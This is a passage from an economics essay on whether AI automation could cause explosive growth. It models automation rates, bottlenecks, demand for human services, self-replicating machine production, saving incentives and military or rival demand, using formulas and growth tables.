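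The last suggestion would add only a sudden jump in machines' abilities to Jones and Tonetti's model. Machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough to do, and investment already produces more of them. A digital worker would amount to a machine that suddenly became good at many tasks, whereas in the simulations machines take over tasks one after another.

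Jones replies to such optimism with the history of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since robot cars raced across the desert in 2005. The example partly supports both sides, because the last few difficult situations took a very long time to solve, but a car that can handle them needs no driver at all. Nordhaus similarly points out that going from two pilots to one in an aircraft doubles the pilots' productivity, while going from one to none makes it infinite.

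Growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over 15% of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.5, and 21% if σ is 0.3. The higher rate is about 12 times the historical rate for private business and five times the rate for computer manufacturing. It would reduce the human share of tasks from 19% to about 2% within a decade. Capital would also have to grow by 30% a year, so the savings requirements worked out earlier would still apply.

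Innovation also creates new tasks for people. Nordhaus describes a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones, in which people could stay useful indefinitely. He thinks automation would win this race if machines became capable enough, because they would also take over the work of automating tasks.

### Bottlenecks and the explosion condition

The simplified explosion condition given earlier uses the share of tasks that machines do (f). When tasks are complements, the machines' share of costs matters instead, because it determines how much output rises when computing power rises by 1%. This cost share shrinks as computing power becomes abundant.

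Hardware research, where the return to effort was 5, shows how much this can matter. Suppose machines do half of the tasks and account for 40% of the costs. The hardware term is then 5 × 40%, or 2, which is above the threshold of 1. If σ is 0.5 and computing power rises tenfold while the number of researchers stays the same, the machines' share of costs falls to about 6%. The term then falls to 0.3, and hardware research can no longer make growth accelerate by itself.

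New automation can offset this. To keep their cost share at 40%, machines must go from doing 50% of the tasks to doing 76% by the time computing power has risen tenfold, 91% after a second tenfold increase, and 97% after a third. At the recent growth rate of AI computing capacity, each tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, so machines would have to reach 97% in under eight years.

Fast enough automation can therefore restore explosive growth, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find. Growth also accelerates in Aghion and colleagues' formula if x keeps rising. The pace in the hardware example is demanding but perhaps not impossible for research that people do mainly on computers. It looks much harder to achieve for research that depends on laboratories and factories.

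*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress in AI would therefore not necessarily bring the forecasts together.

### Services that people want from people

All of this concerns tasks that machines cannot yet do. Some services might stay human even if machines could do everything, because customers want a person to provide them.

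Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include both kinds. One is rewiring a renovated building. Few customers care who installs their wiring, so electricians would lose this work as soon as robots did it better and more cheaply. Another is professional sport. A robot that could outrun every sprinter would not replace them, because spectators want to see what people can do. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for decades, but people still follow human tournaments.

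In care work, a machine could lift a patient, watch for falls and give out medicine at night, and many patients might prefer a machine for some of these tasks. But a patient who wants company may want it from someone who actually cares about them. As machines improve, a nurse's job could shrink to providing this company, or grow as nurses provide more of it, depending on how much people want. In religion, some services may exclude machines by definition, if a congregation does not accept that a machine can give a blessing.

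Voters may insist that people make laws, judge criminal cases and approve dangerous uses of AI, even if machines could do these jobs well. But such oversight is often a step in producing something else. If every new drug or power station needs a person's approval, and people can read only so fast, oversight limits production just as a task that machines cannot do would. Governments could loosen this limit by having people check samples or set general rules, but they would give up some control.

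Employment figures alone do not show which of the two reasons applies. Jones notes that there are more radiologists today, at higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans, although patients may also like having a human doctor. If Jones is right, radiologists' jobs depend on tasks that machines cannot yet do, and demand for radiologists could fall quickly once machines can do those tasks.

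### How strong would the preference have to be?

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a preference for human-made goods would survive, and the rising relative price of human work is one reason to share that doubt. If machine productivity grew by 30% a year, compounded continuously, and human productivity did not grow, the human version of a service would cost about 20 times as much as the machine version after ten years, 400 times after 20 and 8,000 times after 30, assuming they cost the same at the start. A customer willing to pay up to 50% extra for a human waiter would switch to a machine within a year and a half.

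Customers would keep choosing the human service at such prices only if they regarded it as a different product that no amount of machine service could replace. In the terms of the first example, σ between the two has to be below 1. This seems plausible for a friend's wedding or a football match, but much less so for tax advice.

However, if incomes rise as fast as the price of an hour of someone's time, people can still afford as many hours as before. Imas argues that richer people care more about relationships and exclusivity, which suggests that demand for human services will grow. What people now pay for handmade goods or live concerts is only a rough guide, because the machine-made alternative is often a different product and is nowhere near thousands of times cheaper.

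The size of the human sector also matters. In the first example, people initially spent 20% of their money on human services. The table shows the same calculation for a sector a tenth as large, with σ still at 0.5.

| Year | GDP growth, human services 20% at start | GDP growth, human services 2% at start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 29% |
| 10 | 14% | 27% |
| 20 | 5% | 21% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 3% |

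The smaller sector delays the slowdown by about 17 years. GDP rises about a thousandfold in the first 30 years, compared with 23-fold when human services start at 20%. If people preferred human providers for only a few services, growth could therefore be close to explosive for a decade or two, even if those services eventually took nearly all spending.

This shift in spending would also change who earns the income. In the example with the larger human sector, human services account for 96% of spending after 30 years, and most of that money would presumably go to the people who provide them. Workers' share of income would then rise. It is therefore hard to see how demand for human services could be strong enough to hold down GDP growth in the earlier scenarios, where workers have almost nothing to spend, unless the demand is for a few stars and most people have no service that anyone wants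 to buy.

Tasks that cannot be automated and services that people do not want from machines can have the same effect on GDP, but they have different effects on the production of machines. If machines cannot repair power lines, a shortage of human repairers slows all production that uses electricity, including the production of more machines. A preference for human musicians does not slow factories in this way. Bayesian Investor accepts that humans may continue to provide sport and dementia care, but argues that companies could keep expanding without these activities.

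## Whether machine production can outgrow consumption

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that demand for human services cannot stop an explosion in physical production. Customers may insist on human musicians and nurses, but a factory can make machine tools without them. Such an explosion requires machines that can build more machines with little human help, and somebody must gain from owning the additional machines.

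### How fast machines could copy themselves

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy from official US tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, combined with data on each industry's equipment. With American production methods from 2017, output could double about once a year if firms reinvested everything, and every 20 months if they reinvested half. Such an economy would consist mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's more technical series, it would not invest in consumer goods, because no factory needs them as inputs.

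Robots would add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. After also allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that with factories running at the pace of a national emergency, the maximum growth rate is 59% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles output in 1.2 years.

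Today's economy would need several years to reach that speed, because it makes too few machine tools and too little metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the economy's size. If people save half of output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Saving more than about 70% would not speed this up, since the industries that make equipment could not expand any faster.

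These calculations only show what industry could physically do. Whether owners would choose to do it depends on what the machines would be worth to them.

### A model with two sectors

Trammell and Korinek describe a simple economy in which machines alone make machines, while machines and people together make consumption goods. If m is the share of machines that build other machines and L is the fixed number of workers,

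change in K = mAK − δK

consumption = [(1 − m)K]^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the percentage by which consumption rises when the consumption sector has 1% more machines. If α is 0.3 and machines grow by 20% a year, consumption grows by 6%. Workers still receive 70% of what people spend on consumption goods, so wages rise along with consumption and firms still have customers. Trammell and Korinek treat this steady labour share as an edge case, because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between machines and people. Machines can keep multiplying at other elasticities.

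The model simplifies one from Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021), which examines what an economy needs in order to grow by accumulating machines, without new technology. One requirement is that robots can reproduce. In the paper's example, a unit of work can produce at most two units of robot services, however much other equipment is available. If a robot does more than half as much work as a person, its work can produce more than one replacement. If it does less, robot makers always need people, and the price of robots rises with wages.

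Another requirement is that some households be patient enough for the return on machines to outweigh their preference for consuming sooner. If both requirements are met, income grows without limit even if some consumer goods, such as live music or hand-made pottery, always need people, provided that machines can take over the production of machines, robots and education. However, Ray and Mookherjee measure income in machine services, so unlimited income growth need not mean a large increase in goods that need people, such as concerts.

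### The falling price of machines

Trammell and Korinek take the division of machines between the two sectors as given. If households choose that division, they have less reason to build more machines as the number of machines grows.

An owner can use a machine to make consumption goods or to make more machines, and the price of a machine adjusts until both uses pay equally well. As machines become more plentiful relative to workers, each one adds less to consumption. If machines grow at the rate g, their price in consumption goods falls at the rate (1 − α)g. Savers therefore earn

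return = A − δ − (1 − α)g.

Consumption grows at αg, so the Euler equation becomes

αg = [A − δ − (1 − α)g − ρ]/η, which gives g = (A − δ − ρ)/(1 − α + ηα).

Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, derived an equivalent formula for an economy where the fixed input is land rather than labour.

If A is 37%, δ is 5% and ρ is 2%, then A − δ − ρ is 30%. With α at 0.3 and η at 2, machines grow by 23% a year and consumption by 7%. A household that gives up $100 of consumption to buy 100 machines at $1 each has about 138 machines a year later. Each is then worth about 85 cents in consumption goods, so the household has $117. The falling price of machines halves the return on saving, from 32% to about 16% a year, compounded continuously.

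| η | Machines, if they make everything | Machines, if consumption needs people | Consumption, if it needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 2 | 15% | 23% | 7% |
| 5 | 6% | 14% | 4% |

*Annual growth with A − δ − ρ at 30% and α at 0.3.*

When η is above 1, machines grow faster if consumption goods need people than if machines make everything. Slow growth in consumption encourages saving, because people who are not getting much richer still value the extra consumption that saving will bring. The falling price discourages saving, but this effect is weaker when η is above 1.

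Saving also adds more to growth in this economy. Rebelo considers households that invest a fixed share of their net income. If they invest 20% in this example, machines grow by 14.5% a year, compared with 6.4% in an economy where machines make everything. Most of the price of consumption goods is the cost of labour, so a modest cut in consumption frees a large share of the machines. When households choose how much to save and η is 2, 76% of machines build other machines, although investment is only 49% of GDP.

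With Binder's figure of 59% for A − δ, the formula gives annual growth of 44% for machines and 13% for consumption. Demand for human labour in consumption goods would then slow the explosion in machines but not prevent it.

### When consumption reaches a ceiling

The incentive to build is weaker if machines and people are complements in making consumption goods. More instruments and concert halls, for example, add little to what a fixed number of musicians can perform. With σ at 0.5, consumption rises towards a ceiling that depends on the number of workers.

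Near the ceiling, a 1% increase in machines reduces what each machine adds to consumption by about 1/σ, or 2%. The price of machines therefore falls at the rate g/σ, and savers earn A − δ − g/σ. Because consumption has almost stopped growing, the Euler equation holds only if this return equals ρ. Solving for g gives

g = σ(A − δ − ρ),

or 15% a year in the example. The curvature of utility no longer matters, since people are hardly getting any richer. If workers become 1% more productive each year, consumption grows by 1% and machines still grow by about 15%.

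In the model, people keep building machines even when consumption has little room to grow. If consumption is 1% below its ceiling, a tenfold increase in machines, which takes about 15 years, brings it to within 0.1%. People build for such a tiny gain because they give up very little to get it, since building a machine takes only other machines' time.

Any cost besides the price of the machine itself would soon outweigh the gain. That price falls by 30% a year, so after 15 years it is about 1% of its original level. If installing a machine took human work worth even 1% of the original price, by then hardly anyone would install more. The 15% is therefore better read as a limiting case than as a forecast of what consumers would pay for.

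Machine production also shrinks as a share of GDP. The number of machines rises by 15% a year while their price falls by 30%, so the value of production falls by about 15%. Suppose machine-building starts at 10% of GDP and adds 1.5 percentage points to growth. Fifteen years later there are more than nine times as many machines, but building them accounts for about 1% of GDP and adds less than 0.2 points. In a related result, Acemoglu and Guerrieri (2004), in *Capital Deepening and Non-Balanced Economic Growth*, found that the sector that relies more on capital grows faster even as capital and labour move out of it.

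Both versions of the model assume that people always want to consume a little more. If they were completely satiated, another machine would be worth nothing to them, even one that could build more machines. Imas describes this case, in which owners leave machines idle and see no reason to build more. Machines that can replicate without workers do not by themselves give owners a reason to use them.

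### Buyers who are not consumers

A reader of Binder's first technical post raised this objection by asking who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that the people controlling AI could engage in military or economic arms races, or try to remake the world to fit an ideology, and that such projects can cost any amount. The reader agreed that this was possible but considered it a special scenario rather than the normal extension of economics.

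Buyers who value machines for their own sake would make growth in the model much faster. Suppose a 1% increase in the number of machines they own is always worth the same to them. In the case with a ceiling on consumption, doubling the number of machines cuts an extra machine's value for consumption to a quarter, but its value for its own sake only to a half. Even if the desire to own machines is weak at first, it eventually outweighs the desire to consume. Nearly all machines then build other machines, and growth approaches A − δ, or 32% a year instead of 15%.

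Two rivals that each cared about the ratio of its machines to the other's would both build as fast as possible, and neither would get ahead. If the value of another machine instead fell to a quarter each time its owner's stock doubled, as the value of extra consumption does when consumption doubles, the desire to own machines would still raise long-run growth, but by an amount that depended on how strong the desire was. The effect would fade away only if the value fell faster.

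Military competition between states is the clearest candidate for a reason machine production could outgrow consumption. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes states that feel they must match each other's new military AI, and reports that China and Russia have set targets of 2028–2030 for major military automation. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output. A state with few people could build a huge arsenal and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use it. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in such a build-up, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

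Military demand does not always favour machines that build machines, because weapons produce nothing. Suppose equipment can make 30% of its own value each year, in either machines or weapons, and nothing wears out. A government that wants the largest possible arsenal by a fixed date should build only machines until three years and four months before that date, and only weapons afterwards. If it fears war next month, it should build weapons immediately. *The Economics of War* (2026) finds, in a model based on Y = AK, that some military spending raises growth by encouraging innovation, but that beyond a certain level it lowers growth by reducing civilian investment.

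A company may build capacity to keep rivals out of a market, even at a poor return. The data-centre boom is some evidence of this, since several companies now invest more than their operations bring in, but the boom would look much the same if they simply expected many customers. Competition for market position could bring investment forward or make it excessive. But shareholders eventually want income, so it probably could not sustain investment for decades unless consumers or governments bought the final output.

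Some wealthy owners may want influence, or projects too large for any present fortune to fund. The high saving of the rich is consistent with this, as is Caballero's assumption that capitalists value wealth for its own sake. But their motives cannot be inferred from how much they save. Owners can also compete for influence without building new machines, by bidding up the price of land, works of art or shares in existing companies, which adds nothing to production.

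There is little direct evidence on how large any of this demand would be. Binder argues from common sense and economic theory that countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to stay competitive. But *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such a world. It notes that a military race would raise saving, while valuable new consumer goods or fear for the future would lower it.

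A few determined builders might still be enough, just as a patient minority of savers can come to own most of the capital. If they started with 1% of all machines and everyone else's stock stayed constant, they would own half after about 14 years at 32% annual growth, or less than eight at Binder's 59%. This does depend on the builders' ambitions, but most people would not have to share them.

### What could hold the builders back

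Rivals could agree to stop, though the Cold War is mixed evidence that they would. The superpowers built far more nuclear warheads than they could plausibly use, but later agreed to limits. Binder thinks a lasting ban on automated industry would be very hard to maintain, because the industry could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would become much richer within a few years. An agreement to slow down might be easier, particularly if a few countries controlled the supply of advanced chips.

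Governments could also tax machine-building. In Rebelo's model, a tax on investment has the same effect on growth as a fall in A. A 50% tax would cut machine growth in the main example from 23% to about 14% a year. A constant tax on consumption would not affect growth, because it does not change the reward for waiting. A government in an arms race would have little reason to tax its own machine-building.

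The assumption that machine production needs no people may also fail. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This works only if they have the right skills and are willing to move. Binder thinks the last tasks would probably be automated before production reached the 20-fold limit, which is plausible but is a forecast about technology.

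Land and natural resources are a weaker constraint at first. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to them below 5%. With a 5% share, a thousandfold increase in machines would lower A, the productivity of machine-building, by only about 29%, from 37% to 26%. Eventually, though, growth would need better technology and would settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would support growth of 20%. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and calculates that an economy running on solar and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

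### Three kinds of explosion

The number of machines, the amount people consume and measured GDP can therefore grow at very different rates in the same economy.

| How the economy works | Machines | Consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines make everything | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Consumption needs people, σ = 1 | 23% | 7% | 15% |
| Consumption needs people, σ = 0.5 | 15% | near 0% | near 0% |
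| The same, with rivals competing to own machines | 32% | near 0% | about 10% |

*Long-run annual growth with A = 37%, δ = 5%, ρ = 2%, η = 2 and, in the second row, α = 0.3. GDP growth weights machines and consumption by their shares of spending. The last row assumes that rivals spend 30% of GDP on machines.*

GDP grows at almost the same rate in the first two rows, although consumption grows twice as fast in the first. In the last row, GDP grows quickly while households gain almost nothing. GDP grows there only because the rivals keep paying for machines that consumers no longer value. With Binder's figure for A − δ, GDP in the second row would grow by about 28% a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth, and consumption by 13%.

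Milder differences of this kind are already normal. Whelan (2001) argues that a two-sector model with faster technological progress in durable goods describes the US economy much better than a one-sector model. In the two-sector model, measured output, consumption, investment and capital all grow at steady but different rates. Given the problems with GDP described earlier, Binder measures growth in physical output instead, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes as easier to measure.

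Research capacity can grow with even less effect on GDP. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of that stock has doubled about every ten months for six years. Yet all spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2% of US GDP in 2024.

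Research could eventually narrow the gap between the growth rates by finding ways for machines to do more of the work of producing consumption goods. If α rose from 0.3 to 0.9 in the main example, consumption growth would rise from 7% to 14% a year, while growth in machines would slow from 23% to 16%. Households getting richer that quickly would have less reason to put off consuming, and would use more of their machines to make consumption goods instead of more machines.
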